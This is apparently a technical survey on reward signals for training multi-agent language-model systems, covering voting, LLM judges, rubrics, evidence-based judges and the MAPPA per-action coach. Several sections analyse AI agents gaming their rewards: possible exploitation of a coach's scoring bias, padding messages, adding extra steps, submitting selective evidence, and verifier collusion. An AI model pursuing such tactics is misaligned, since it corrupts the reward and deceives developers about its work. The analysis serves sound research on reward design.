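CoMAS's best result is a gain of 19.8 points in AutoGen, a framework in which agents converse. The gain mostly recovers lost performance, since untrained agents did far worse conversing in AutoGen than one agent did alone, and the trained team still scored below a single untrained agent. TTRL made the AutoGen team worse on all seven benchmarks but helped single agents on several, so a reward that improves one agent can harm a team. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TTRL, because its voting doesn't work for coding and many science tasks, where Xue and colleagues substituted dummy rewards.

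Two agents built on different base models gained more from CoMAS than two copies of one model did. This fits the analysis in *Co-RL*, since different models are less likely to make the same mistake.

### What the evidence covers for orchestrators

None of these experiments trains an orchestrator to spawn, delegate or stop. CoMAS comes closest because it trains a team, but it picks the acting agent at random and fixes the order of turns in advance.

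| Signal | Labels still needed | Where tested | Used there as a training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit process reward, Yuan and colleagues | Outcomes | Single models, mathematics | No |
| FreePRM, Sun and colleagues | Outcomes | Single models, mathematics | No |
| Progress advantage, Oh and colleagues | None beyond the earlier training | Single agents with tools; failed team runs | No |
| Unsupervised process rewards, Gadetsky and colleagues | None | Single models, mathematics | Yes |
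| Majority vote and confidence, He and colleagues | None | Single models, mathematics | Yes |
| Discussion, Xue and colleagues | None | Small teams with fixed turns | Yes |

The same gap appears across the field. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, 23 assign credit to individual agents and only 8 to the orchestrator.

The progress advantage looks like the most promising way to fill that gap. A developer could restore the text just before a decision and compare the scores for calling the checking agent and for stopping, without running either branch. The scores would be only as good as the earlier reinforcement learning, and a model that had never managed sub-agents during that training would have had little chance to learn which delegations help.

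Voting fits orchestration less well. Two good plans rarely match word for word, so the vote has to be on the final answer, and every decision in a winning rollout then gets the same credit. If the output is a full report on speed limits, the developer has to extract a figure from it before votes can be counted. Frozen sub-agents can also repeat the same mistake across the whole batch. If the search agent confuses injuries with deaths for one city, it will probably do so for others, and a larger batch will not cancel these errors because they all point in the same direction.

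## How a language-model judge is built

When answers vary too much for a vote, a language model can act as a judge and evaluate each one. A judge can grade almost any text. Its verdict depends on the material it reads, the criteria it applies and its prior training.

### From the trace to a number

The developer first chooses what the judge reads. For the speed-limit question, this could be the final report alone, the report with a reference answer, or the whole trace. The report is quick to read but doesn't show where its figures came from. If the search agent returned injury counts instead of deaths for one city, the report may still label them as deaths, and only the trace contains the original table. But the trace is long, and most of it is irrelevant to any given criterion.

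The judge also needs criteria. An instruction to rate the report from 1 to 10 leaves the model to decide what quality means. A rubric lists separate criteria, often written for one question and usually weighted. Lambert reprints a prompt that has a language model write rubrics for science questions. The prompt specifies 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for things a good answer contains and −1 or −2 for common mistakes.

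A shorter rubric for the speed-limit report might work out like this, if the judge can see the trace:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the change in road deaths over five years | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Gives a source for every city's figures | 4 | no | 0 |
| Explains how it handled missing years | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Compares the cities with others that kept the old limit | 2 | yes | 2 |
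| Counts injuries as deaths | −2 | yes | −2 |

reward = points ÷ sum of the positive weights = 8 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.57

A judge given only the report would probably miss the confusion between injuries and deaths, and the reward would be 10 ÷ 14, or 0.71.

A weighted sum also lets small merits make up for missing something essential. A report that never states the change in deaths but does everything else right gets 9 ÷ 14, or 0.64, which is higher than the score of the report in the table. The science prompt describes some criteria as essential, meaning that an answer without them is invalid, but a plain sum does not enforce this. The developer can do so by setting the reward to 0 when an answer fails an essential criterion, much as ToolOrchestra does when a rollout fails its task.

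Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that an ordinary outcome check is a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. Rubrics can also supplement such a check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions that an outcome check would accept because their answers are correct.

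Many judges write a critique before they give a verdict. A program then turns the text into a number, most simply by extracting a score the judge wrote at the end. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives. One asks the judge a yes-or-no question and uses the probability of "yes" as the score, so a report with a probability of 0.9 ranks above one with 0.6, even though the judge would probably approve both. The other adds an output layer that produces a number after the critique.

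### One report at a time, or two

A pointwise judge scores one output at a time. A pairwise judge compares two and picks the better one, which can reveal small differences that separate scores would miss. But GRPO needs a number for each rollout, so the developer has to convert the choices into scores, for example the share of comparisons each rollout wins.

The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of candidates. With n candidates there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, which is 28 for eight candidates and 4,950 for 100. A pointwise judge needs only one call per candidate. If the developer runs each comparison in both orders, in case the judge favours whichever report comes first, 100 candidates require 9,900 calls.

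A judge can make fewer comparisons by running a knockout tournament or by comparing every rollout with one reference rollout from the group. The second method takes only seven comparisons for a group of eight, but the result depends on which rollout is the reference. If the reference has the best report, the other seven all lose, and the comparisons don't show which of them are better.

Comparisons are nevertheless cheaper to collect from people than consistent scores for single answers. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, use comparison data to train a pointwise judge. Each training example is a question with two answers, one of which people preferred. The judge reads the answers separately and writes four critiques of each, every one ending in a score. A score for the preferred answer earns +1 if it is above the rejected answer's average, and −1 if it is not. A score for the rejected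 answer earns +1 if it is below the preferred answer's average. With invented scores:

| Answer | Four scores | Average | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 7, 8, 5, 8 | 7 | +1, +1, −1, +1 |
| Rejected | 6, 4, 7, 5 | 5.5 | +1, +1, −1, +1 |

GRPO treats each row as a group, so it makes the critiques that led to the 5 and the 7 less likely. If people called the preferred answer "much better", a score has to be more than one point on the correct side of the other answer's average, and the rejected answer's 6 would earn −1 too.

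Song and colleagues also tried a reward that grew with the gap between the scores. Training collapsed because the judge kept pushing scores apart after it had the order right. The version with averages rewards only the correct order.

With the same base model and about 21,000 human-labelled pairs, the pointwise judge averaged 77.1% on two tests of judges, compared with 77.7% for a pairwise judge and 71.6% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The pointwise judge gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of cases. Averaging eight scores per answer cut ties to 0.47% and raised accuracy across four tests from 77.2% to 81.4%.

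The judge also worked as a training reward, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score from 47.9% to 54.0% on parts of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and to 56.6% when the judge scored each answer four times. Scoring each answer in a group of eight once takes eight calls, while RRM, a competing pairwise method, makes 32 comparisons. These experiments used single models answering questions, and Song and colleagues dropped training examples with inputs longer than 3,072 tokens. Orchestration traces are far longer, so the result is encouraging for judging short reports but provides little evidence about judging traces.

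### Where a judge's competence comes from

The quickest way to get a judge is to write a prompt for a strong general model. Lambert thinks this is usually enough, because companies already train their leading models to evaluate text. He makes an exception for work that involves a lot of private information, and judging the traces of a company's own agent team could well be such work.

A smaller model can also learn to imitate a strong judge. Auto-J, for example, was trained on a more powerful model's judgments. The smaller model costs less to run, but training it on the stronger model's judgments doesn't correct the mistakes in them.

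If a task has known answers, a developer can produce examples of bad work in bulk. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) did this for tool calls by taking public datasets that pair each request with the correct call, having 11 models attempt the requests, and keeping the calls that differed from the correct one. It also replaced function and parameter names with random strings so that the models could not reproduce calls from their training data. This produced 180,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect call.

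ToolRM's reward models return only a number, though the same pairs could train a judge that writes critiques. When the largest version chose among 32 attempts by Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 64.4%. Qwen3-32B, which is more than 50 times as large as Qwen3-0.6B, reached 63.8% with one greedy attempt.

The results were less convincing on multi-turn tasks, which are closer to an orchestrator's work. Selection helped all five Qwen3 models on these tasks but hurt all four xLAM models, which specialise in tool calls, lowering one model's score by 5.4 points. The method of collecting errors is also limited because it treats any call that differs from the stored one as wrong. This is reasonable for a database query but not for a brief to a sub-agent, since two differently worded briefs can be equally good.

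Reinforcement learning can train a judge by rewarding correct verdicts. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained judges this way to decide whether a statement in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, has the same meaning as a problem in ordinary words. Lean's compiler can't supply the reward, because it can only reject malformed code, and a well-formed statement may still leave out a condition.

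The reward therefore came from expert labels on 4,000 examples, half of them correct. The judge got 1 if its verdict matched the label and its output had the right format, and 0 otherwise. The compiler filtered statements and supplied error messages.

Training mostly made Qwen3-32B a stricter judge. Its accuracy on 500 test statements rose only from 85.6% to 87.0%, but it accepted 14.4% of the wrong statements, down from 24.8%, and rejected 11.6% of the correct ones, up from 4.0%. This trade-off is worthwhile when the system can try again after a rejection.

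Peng and colleagues tested such a system on 50 problems and had people check the results. A translation model wrote a faithful Lean statement for 38% of the problems in one attempt, for 54% when it retried until the code compiled, and for 84% when it retried until a trained judge also approved. Mangannavar and colleagues' planning system could use such a judge, because its validator tests plans against a description the system wrote itself.

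### From a constitution to rubrics

Training on a model's judgments became prominent with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. The developers wrote a list of principles, called the constitution. In the first stage, a model answered a question, criticised its answer against a principle from the list, and revised it, usually several times. The developers then trained the model on the revised answers.

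In the second stage, a model read two answers along with one or more principles and chose the better answer. Early versions compared the probabilities of the letters A and B. These choices replaced people's choices in the training data for a reward model, and reinforcement learning went on as usual. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

Researchers at Meta and New York University introduced self-rewarding models in 2024. A self-rewarding model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself and trains on the resulting preferences. Because the same model is both policy and judge, training changes both. This avoids building a separate judge, but Lambert notes that language models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models.

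Rubrics for individual prompts spread in late 2024 and 2025, as developers tried to use reinforcement learning on tasks without a checkable answer. Developers have since applied these rubrics to long reports and research agents, which brings the method close to the speed-limit question.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Shared errors do more damage than unrelated ones, as in majority voting. If a judge always favours longer reports, every batch of training pushes the orchestrator to write them. Lambert recommends starting with AI feedback and expects larger operations to eventually add human data.

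### Judges that gather evidence

A judge that only reads a finished trace cannot look up anything the trace leaves out. Most attempts to fix this concern agents that operate apps and websites through the screen. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tension between making rewards reliable and scaling them to many tasks, which is leading developers to combine fixed rules, judges and learned rewards.

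*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge its own agent. After the first agent finishes, a general model works out what should now be true and writes a task to check it. If the job was to take two photos, the task is to look for two new photos in the gallery. A second agent does this in the live environment. The general model then compares what the two agents found and decides whether the job succeeded.

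Checking whether a task was done is often easier than doing it. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the same agent completed 66.7% of the checks in an average of 6.2 steps, compared with 53.6% of the original tasks in 14.7 steps. For the speed-limit report, a checking task might be to open the cited statistics page and read the figure's column heading. This would catch the confusion between injuries and deaths even if the trace had recorded only the number.

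ProRe's verdicts were right 93.7% of the time on average, compared with 88.4% for the best method that only read the trace. In one set of tests, failed runs that the judge accepted made up 7.7% of all runs without live checks and 2.6% with repeated live checks. When ProRe decided which attempt to keep, an agent's success rate rose from 56.5% to 67.2%.

Dai and colleagues also derive a formula for this kind of selection, which implies a limit. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, and the judge is right with probability c whether or not the run succeeded. The probability that an accepted run is a real success is

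pc ÷ [pc + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

If c is 0.9, this value is 0.9 for an agent that succeeds half the time but only 0.5 for one that succeeds one time in ten. More attempts cannot raise the final success rate above this value, so hard tasks need a much better judge. ProRe costs about $0.06 per task, or $0.48 for a group of eight rollouts. Dai and colleagues left the use of ProRe in reinforcement learning to future work.

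In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained with evidence and made the agent responsible for collecting it. When the agent finishes, it submits a short list of step numbers from its own run. The software looks up the action at each step and the environment's direct response, so the agent can choose its evidence but can't rewrite it. The agent can also take extra steps to create evidence, such as opening a settings page to show that a switch is on.

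The judge, DeepSeek-R1, treats anything missing from the evidence as not having happened. Relevant evidence adds 0.2 to the score, even if it proves failure, and a completed task adds another 0.8. Badly formatted output subtracts 1.0. The judge evaluates the evidence three times, and at least two verdicts must be positive. If each evaluation wrongly accepted 20% of failures and the errors were independent, the majority rule would cut this to 10.4%. But evaluations by the same model will often share a mistake, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

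On AndroidLab, a benchmark with 138 phone tasks, Qwen3-8B improved from 10.1% to 36.2%. Imitating runs by two much larger models accounted for 16.7 points of the gain and reinforcement learning for 9.4. For Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning added only 0.3 points. Cai and colleagues tested on one benchmark and saw signs that the agents were overfitting their 726 training tasks.

I would expect selective evidence to be a bigger problem for an orchestrator.

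The software can verify that a snapshot is real but not that it is representative. An agent could take a snapshot of a switch in the right position and then accidentally change it back. An orchestrator could submit the searches that went well and omit the one that returned injuries. Requiring separate evidence for every city would help with such omissions.

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward function instead of the evidence. For each training question, an agent picks a fitting reward function from a library. If none fits, it downloads a suitable reward model from the internet or writes a program, such as one that runs code against tests. A new function has to pass a check before it joins the library.

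Feng and colleagues trained single models on a mixture of mathematics, coding, translation and chat. The average score rose from 37.8 to 41.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, a relative gain of 10.4%, and by 61.9% for Qwen3-8B, which started lower. When they used one fixed reward model for every task, Llama's score on GSM8K fell from 60.5% to 11.3%, which shows that a reward can fail badly outside the tasks it suits.

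A plain GPT-5 judge came fairly close to RLAR, with an average of 39.9 for Llama, but RLAR used about 80% fewer paid tokens. The GPT-5 judge did better on chat, although GPT-5 also graded the chat answers in the final test, which may have favoured the GPT-5 judge. In a separate test of choosing reward models, RLAR's selector reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 87.2% for the best single model.

### What people still decide

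Some of these judges use human labels that are easy to identify, such as people's preferences in Song and colleagues' work and experts' verdicts in Peng and colleagues'. In other judges, the human input is less visible. The prompt for science rubrics includes a reference answer, so a rubric written entirely by a model can still rest on an answer a person wrote. A general model given no rubric applies preferences from its earlier training, which usually included people's choices between answers. Its developer may never have published those choices.

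Rubrics make such preferences easier to inspect, but someone still has to choose the criteria. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues list criteria that users write, criteria that a model derives from the instruction, and shared libraries that people and models build together. They also warn that a rubric that omits an important requirement can produce a misleading reward even when the judge's critique reads well.

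The weights matter as much as the criteria. Suppose a second speed-limit report states the change in deaths and gives every source, but doesn't explain the missing years or compare the cities with others. It earns 9 points under the rubric above, beating the first report's 8. If the developer lowers the weight for sources from 4 to 2, the second report earns 7 and loses. Training would then favour an orchestrator that explains its method over one that cites its sources, even though the judge's verdict on every criterion stayed the same.

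## Scoring each agent's actions with a judge

Most of the judges described so far grade a finished report or decide whether a run succeeded. A judge can also score every action in a run, which gives an agent team process rewards without human step labels or branching runs. Li, Ren and Yan (2026) trained two teams this way in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* and called the method MAPPA.

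### What the coach reads and whom it blames

One of the teams builds prediction models for tasks like those on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. A data engineer prepares the data and saves it to files, a modeler trains a model on those files, and an analyst uses the model to write a file of predictions. The order never changes and there is no orchestrator, so the experiments test whether a judge can usefully score team members, but not whether it can score decisions to spawn or delegate.

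A larger language model scores each action from 0 to 10 after reading the agent's role and input, the action, and any tool results, including error messages. Li and colleagues call this model a coach because it considers each action in context, whereas they use "judge" for a model that applies a fixed rubric to a final output. The difference is smaller than these definitions suggest, since the coach's prompt for data science contains a fairly detailed rubric.

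Suppose the data engineer saves the training data but forgets X_test.pkl, the file of test data. The modeler doesn't need that file and works normally. The analyst then tries to load it and crashes. With a shared outcome reward, all three agents would get the same penalty. The coach, however, receives a list of the files that earlier agents saved, and its prompt states that the data engineer is at fault if X_test.pkl is not among them. *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task*, a web page by the same researchers, gives these scores for such a case:

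| Agent | What the record contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Saved the training files but no test file | 3 |
| Modeler | Received what it needed and saved its model | 8 |
| Analyst | Tried to load a file that never existed | 6 |

The scoring guide in the prompt doesn't fit these numbers well. It assigns 2 or 3 points to code that "crashed due to upstream failures", which describes the analyst, and 6 or 7 to code that ran and saved most of its files, which describes the data engineer. A coach that followed the guide literally would blame the analyst instead of the data engineer. But the prompt also includes an instruction to blame the responsible agent, so the scores depend on which instruction the coach gives more weight.

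The coach can also find faults that produce no error message. In one evaluation, a data engineer agent created new features for predicting strokes, but its code would drop them because it had listed the columns to process before adding the features. The coach noticed this and gave the action the equivalent of 6 out of 10.

The researchers stress that the coach can blame the right agent for the missing file without counterfactual runs. That works here because the list of files shows what caused the crash, but orchestration errors often leave less clear evidence. If the search agent in the speed-limit example returns injuries instead of deaths, every file exists and every program runs. The coach has to notice a wrong column heading and then decide whether to blame the search agent, the orchestrator's vague brief, or the checking agent that passed the table. Zhang's credit-assignment survey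 sorts evidence about an action's effect into four tiers, from rerunning the system from a restored state down to predictions and proxies, and a coach's score belongs near the bottom.

Li and colleagues propose a second pass that would use the outcome, though they haven't tested it. The coach would start from the final result, attribute part of it to the last agent, and pass the unexplained part back to the agent before. Each action's reward would then be

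reward = α × local score + β × share of the outcome

where α and β are weights. A good brief in a run that failed for other reasons would keep its local score and get little blame for the outcome. But the share of the outcome would still be the coach's opinion, reached in words and then converted to a number.

### From scores to training updates

Each score becomes a reward between 0 and 1, minus a small penalty for drifting from the original model. MAPPA then computes a return-to-go for each action, which is the sum of its own reward and the rewards of that agent's later actions:

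return-to-go at step t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_last

Suppose the coding agent takes three actions on the speed-limit question, which the coach scores 6, 3 and 8. Without the drift penalty, the returns are:

| Action | Reward | Return-to-go | Lowest reward from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads the table | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Estimates the missing years badly | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Corrects the estimates | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

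The sum credits early actions for making later ones possible, but it also gives the worst action a higher return than the best one because it came earlier. Since scores are never negative, extra actions also add to the total. An agent that finishes the job in one action scored 9 has a return of 0.9, while an agent that takes three actions scored 5 has a return of 1.5 for the first of them. MAPPA limits the data engineer to three turns, the modeler to five and the analyst to two, which caps this incentive but doesn't remove it.

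The last column of the table follows PURE, a single-model method described in Zhang's survey. PURE values a step by the lowest future reward instead of the sum of future rewards, because a model trained on sums can learn to add safe steps that score well but contribute nothing. When the minimum is used, an extra step can never raise the value of an earlier one.

According to the paper's appendix, the sum covers only one agent's own actions, so the analyst's crash doesn't lower the data engineer's return. Only the coach's low score penalises the data engineer for the missing file, which means credit assignment between agents depends entirely on the coach being right.

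The last step converts returns into advantages. GRPO compares rollouts that start from the same prompt, but in a team, only the first agent gets the same input each time. If the search agent produces eight different tables in eight rollouts, the coding agent faces eight different situations, and a better score may just reflect a better table. A developer could freeze the earlier agents' output and train each agent separately, but this requires separate rollouts for every agent and prevents the agents from adapting to one another. Li and colleagues chose REINFORCE++, which subtracts the average return of the whole batch, across all agents and questions, and divides by the batch's standard deviation. They add that the larger pool reduces the variance from noisy scores.

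Pooling unlike agents has a cost, however. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, analyse GRPO in teams where all agents share one average μ and one standard deviation σ. For an agent whose own rewards have average μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, the expected squared size of an update is roughly proportional to

(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) ÷ σ²

If an agent's rewards have the same spread as the pool's but their average is three standard deviations from the pool's average, this factor is 10. Using each agent's own average and standard deviation brings it back to 1.

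They tested this on a team with a verifier that decides whether to call a search agent, the closest thing to an orchestrator in these experiments. When each agent had its own 7-billion-parameter model, the team trained with ordinary GRPO learned to stop searching altogether, and average accuracy was 28.0%. Per-agent normalisation raised it to 43.8%. When the agents shared one model, the gain was only about one percentage point.

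Feng and colleagues used outcome rewards, so their results don't show that MAPPA had the same problem. But MAPPA's agents did receive different average scores from the coach. At the best data-science checkpoint, the data engineer averaged 5.1, the modeler 5.3 and the analyst 7.2.

### Results in mathematics and data science

In the mathematics experiment, a problem solver drafts a solution, a code executor can check it with Python, and a verifier gives the final answer. All three start from the same model, but each has its own weights during training. Li and colleagues trained the team on 512 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the coach. They tested it on 30 AIME problems from 2025 and 32 from AMC, a slightly easier competition, giving the team four attempts at each problem.

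| Model used for all three agents | AIME before | AIME best | AMC before | AMC best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 24.2% | 29.2% | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.2% | 66.7% | 78.1% | 85.9% |

The gains range from 5.0 to 17.5 points on AIME and from 7.8 to 17.2 on AMC. The smallest gain, 5.0 points, is six more correct answers in 120 attempts. In a further test, each agent after the first received only the previous agent's output, without the original question. The gains for Qwen3-4B shrank to 5.8 points on AIME and 3.9 on AMC. An orchestrator's sub-agents often work with similarly limited context, so these smaller gains may be a better guide to the gains an orchestrator would get.

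The data-science team used Qwen3-4B for all three agents and trained on 64 tasks from DSBench, a benchmark of data-science work. The main text names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the coach, while the appendix lists a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Only six tasks remained for testing. Four were classification tasks, where the model predicts a category, such as whether a patient will have a stroke, and two were regression tasks, where it predicts a number. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts of successful runs:

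| Test runs | Before training | Epoch 11 | Epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Regression | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| All | 12 of 24 (50.0%) | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |

The table includes epoch 11 (an epoch is one pass through the training tasks) because it had the highest success rate. Li and colleagues tested the team 42 times, once every two training steps, and acknowledge that reporting the best checkpoint may make the results look better than they are. This selection could account for the whole rise. If the true success rate had stayed at 50% and the runs were independent, a test of 24 runs would have at least 16 successes 7.6% of the time, and at least one of 42 such tests would do so about 96% of the time.

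Training probably helped somewhat. Among successful runs, the typical regression error fell from 9.8% to 8.0% of the range by epoch 21, and regression kept its higher success rate for ten epochs. But each result comes from a single training run, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would recur if training were repeated.

The comparisons are also with the same teams before training, not with teams trained on outcome rewards. As Zhang's survey points out, the gains don't establish that scoring each action is generally better. *BIRD-RL* (2026), which trains an agent to repair database queries, found that additional proxy rewards could lead to reward hacking, so it rewarded only the result of running the final query.

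Both experiments in the MAPPA paper used some ground truth labels, although the abstract describes supervision "without ground truth labels". When the coach scored the last agent's final action, it received the correct answer or the measured quality of the predictions. It scored earlier actions without this information. The method thus replaces labels on intermediate steps, which are the expensive ones, but the experiments didn't test it without reference answers. At Gemini 2.5 Flash prices, the coach cost an estimated $50 to $150 per training run. Waiting for its replies was the main bottleneck in the mathematics experiment.

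### Higher scores for regression

After epoch 11, regression held its gain while classification fell back to its starting level. Li and colleagues looked for a cause in the coach's scores and found that it rated every agent higher on regression tasks, by these numbers of points:

| Stage of training | Gap for the data engineer | Gap for the modeler | Gap for the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.15 | 0.51 | 1.80 |
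| After 11 epochs | 1.40 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| After 21 epochs | 1.67 | 1.02 | 0.77 |

They hypothesise that the agents learned to exploit this preference. Their web page states as fact that the agents "discovered and exploited" it. A LessWrong post about the project, *how to train any multiagent systems end to end from ai*, likewise says that the agents figured it out and optimised for the coach instead of the task.

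That goes well beyond the evidence, which is a correlation in one training run. The drop in classification is two runs out of 16. The gap in scores may not be a bias, because regression runs succeeded more often from the start and may have deserved higher scores. Establishing a bias would require comparing the coach's scores for regression and classification actions of equal quality.

Part of the gap may come from the prompt, which caps the analyst's score based on the quality of the predictions, although the researchers say they didn't program the preference. In classification tasks, a ROC-AUC below 0.55 limits the analyst to 3 points, where guessing gives 0.5. In regression tasks, an error between 25% and 50% of the range of true values still allows up to 6 points. If those values are spread evenly over the range, predicting the average every time gives an error of about 29%, so an analyst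 whose model has learned nothing can get up to 6 points on such a regression task but only 3 on a classification task. This can't be the whole explanation, because the caps don't apply to the data engineer, whose gap grew the most.

The exploitation hypothesis has a further difficulty, which is that the agents can't choose their tasks. If the coach added 1.5 points to every regression action, good or bad, an agent could do nothing to collect more of the bonus, apart from taking extra turns. The bonus could still distort training through the normalisation. Suppose that good attempts deserve a 7 and poor ones a 5 on both kinds of task, and that each attempt is a single action:

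| Attempt | Coach's score | Advantage, averaged over the batch | Advantage, averaged per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good regression | 8.5 | +1.4 | +1 |
| Poor regression | 6.5 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Good classification | 7 | +0.2 | +1 |
| Poor classification | 5 | −1.4 | −1 |

With the batch-wide average, the good classification attempt gets hardly any reinforcement and the poor regression attempt hardly any penalty. This shift would cancel out over a very large number of samples, because reinforcing every output in proportion to how often the agent writes it leaves the probabilities unchanged. But each batch in this experiment had 16 tasks with two attempts at each, far too few for that. Training could therefore have become noisier in different ways on classification and regression, without any agent learning what the coach prefers.

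Neither explanation has been tested. A developer could tell them apart by subtracting each task type's average score before normalising. If classification still declined, a constant bonus would not be the cause.

### A judge that tracks its own scoring

Li and colleagues blame the coach's lack of memory. The coach scores each action separately, without seeing its earlier scores or being told that its scores are used for training, so it can't detect that one kind of task keeps getting more points. *Agent-as-a-Coach* proposes making the judge an agent with a persistent memory and running statistics on its own scores. This judge can take several turns before scoring. It looks up its scoring history, checks for differences between task types, and writes notes to help calibrate later scores.

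Suppose a judge with memory and tools finds that its scores average 7 for the search agent and 5 for the coding agent. It could reread some of the actions to check whether the search agent really did better work. A fixed correction would remove the gap even if the search agent's work was better, so memory and tools could be worth the extra computation here.

The evidence so far is preliminary. On DSBench, with three Qwen3-4B agents, performance on classification and regression moved in opposite directions. The abstract interprets these swings as adaptive rebalancing that a judge without memory "cannot generate". That claim is too strong, because two kinds of task that compete for the same model weights could alternate for other reasons, such as noise in small batches. The abstract also doesn't report success rates, and swings in opposite directions can leave the average unchanged.

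Changing the scoring during training is also risky. If the judge raises its classification scores because progress has stalled, the same action can earn 5 points one week and 6 the next. The reward then partly measures the judge's training strategy, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better work. The LessWrong post similarly concedes that a smarter coach might catch agents gaming it or might just produce more sophisticated failures.

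A fixed judge can become less accurate as the work it scores changes. *PromptOps* (2026) defines judge drift as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the human standard it is supposed to apply, caused by new kinds of cases. Its experiments tested deployed judges rather than judges used in reinforcement learning, but training an orchestrator also changes the cases to be scored. Repeatedly rewriting the judge's prompt using accumulated feedback could restore performance, though the results and costs varied with the judge model, the rewriting method and the timing. A record of past scores can't replace that feedback, because a judge that has always made the same mistakes will look consistent in that record.

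*LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) addresses the loss of detail when a judge's written assessment is reduced to a single number. Its coach turns each assessment into general lessons, a teacher model answers with those lessons in its prompt, and the policy learns to imitate the teacher. For an orchestrator, a lesson could be that a brief must define what counts as a road death, which is more useful than a score of 4. Any mistaken preference of the coach would also pass into the lessons.

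### Padded messages and shared mistakes

When a judge scores messages, agents can raise their scores by writing more. Zhang calls this communication padding in a survey of agent teams and reports it in systems where agents debate. In the speed-limit example, the search agent might surround a table of six cities with paragraphs on its search strategy and the limits of official statistics. A judge that gives higher scores for thoroughness rewards this, but the orchestrator has to process the extra tokens and find the table.

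One countermeasure, which Zhang attributes to the Debate-as-Reward method, is to reward how a debate is resolved rather than how long the messages are. Similarly, training could reward a checking agent when its objection leads to a correct change in the report, but determining whether the change was correct again requires an outcome check.

Agents don't always pad their responses. In MAPPA's mathematics experiment, all three Qwen3-4B agents wrote shorter responses as training went on. The coach was prompted to check whether each agent had stayed within its length limit, which may have helped. However, the code executor called its tool more often. Each call can lead to another turn with its own score, so summing the rewards favours tool calls even when they are only moderately useful. The team's accuracy also rose, which suggests that many of the calls were worthwhile.

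Judges can also favour text that resembles their own, which is known as self-preference. If the judge and the orchestrator come from the same model family, the orchestrator's ordinary style may earn it extra points. A misunderstanding that both models share is worse, because training can reinforce it. For example, if both take "casualties" to mean deaths, although the word usually includes injuries, the orchestrator may accept a table of casualties as a count of deaths and the judge may reward it for doing so.

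Zhang calls it verifier collusion when a judge and a policy from the same model family drift together until the reward carries no information. Shared errors can cause this without any agreement between the two models. If the judge is frozen, only the policy can drift, towards whatever the judge already favours. Both can drift if the developer also trains the judge or uses one model for both jobs, as in self-rewarding training. Li and colleagues suggest training the coach as a member of the team, but leave open whether this system could avoid settling into a useless pattern without outside supervision.

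Zhang finds that most countermeasures detect collusion without preventing it. He cites Peng and colleagues' judge of Lean statements as an exception because it relies on a formal checker rather than another model's preferences. However, that judge's reward came from expert labels, so most of the protection against collusion came from the experts.

Choosing a judge from another model family helps with some of these errors, but MAPPA's Gemini coach still gave regression higher scores while training Qwen agents. Li and colleagues suggest combining several coaches from different companies. If one of three coaches gives regression an extra 1.5 points and the others give it none, averaging reduces the bonus to 0.5, but it has no effect if all three give regression the same bonus.

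Accurate scores may not be enough either. *S3Gym* (2026) had single models play games and score their own steps, and analysed 116,117 steps from 98 runs. The scores were only partly reliable, and accurate scoring did not consistently lead to better play at the next test. To improve, the models also had to turn the feedback into better rules and ways of exploring.

Having other judges score the same outputs can show whether an improvement is specific to the training judge. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) did this after training single models to answer questions and predict a judge's scores for their answers. The gains persisted with judges not used in training. The paper also shows that base models can approximate a judge's scores before this training starts, so a policy may already be able to predict fairly well which outputs the judge will score highly.

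## Testing a judge before training with it

Comparing a judge with other judges can expose an unusual preference, but not a mistake that all of them make. To find shared mistakes, a developer needs labels from people or from a check whose result the judge never sees. Labelling a few hundred rollouts is practical even when labelling all of them is not, and the developer can use the judge's errors on this sample to estimate its errors on the rest.

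### Error rates in a labelled sample

Suppose people label a sample of speed-limit reports as right or wrong, and the judge then accepts or rejects the same reports without seeing the labels. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right reports that the judge accepts. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong reports that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted reports that are right. It depends on both the judge and how often the orchestrator succeeds.

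A judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10% would give these results on 1,000 rollouts:

| | 20% of rollouts succeed | 2% of rollouts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 190 of 200 | 19 of 20 |
| Failures accepted | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
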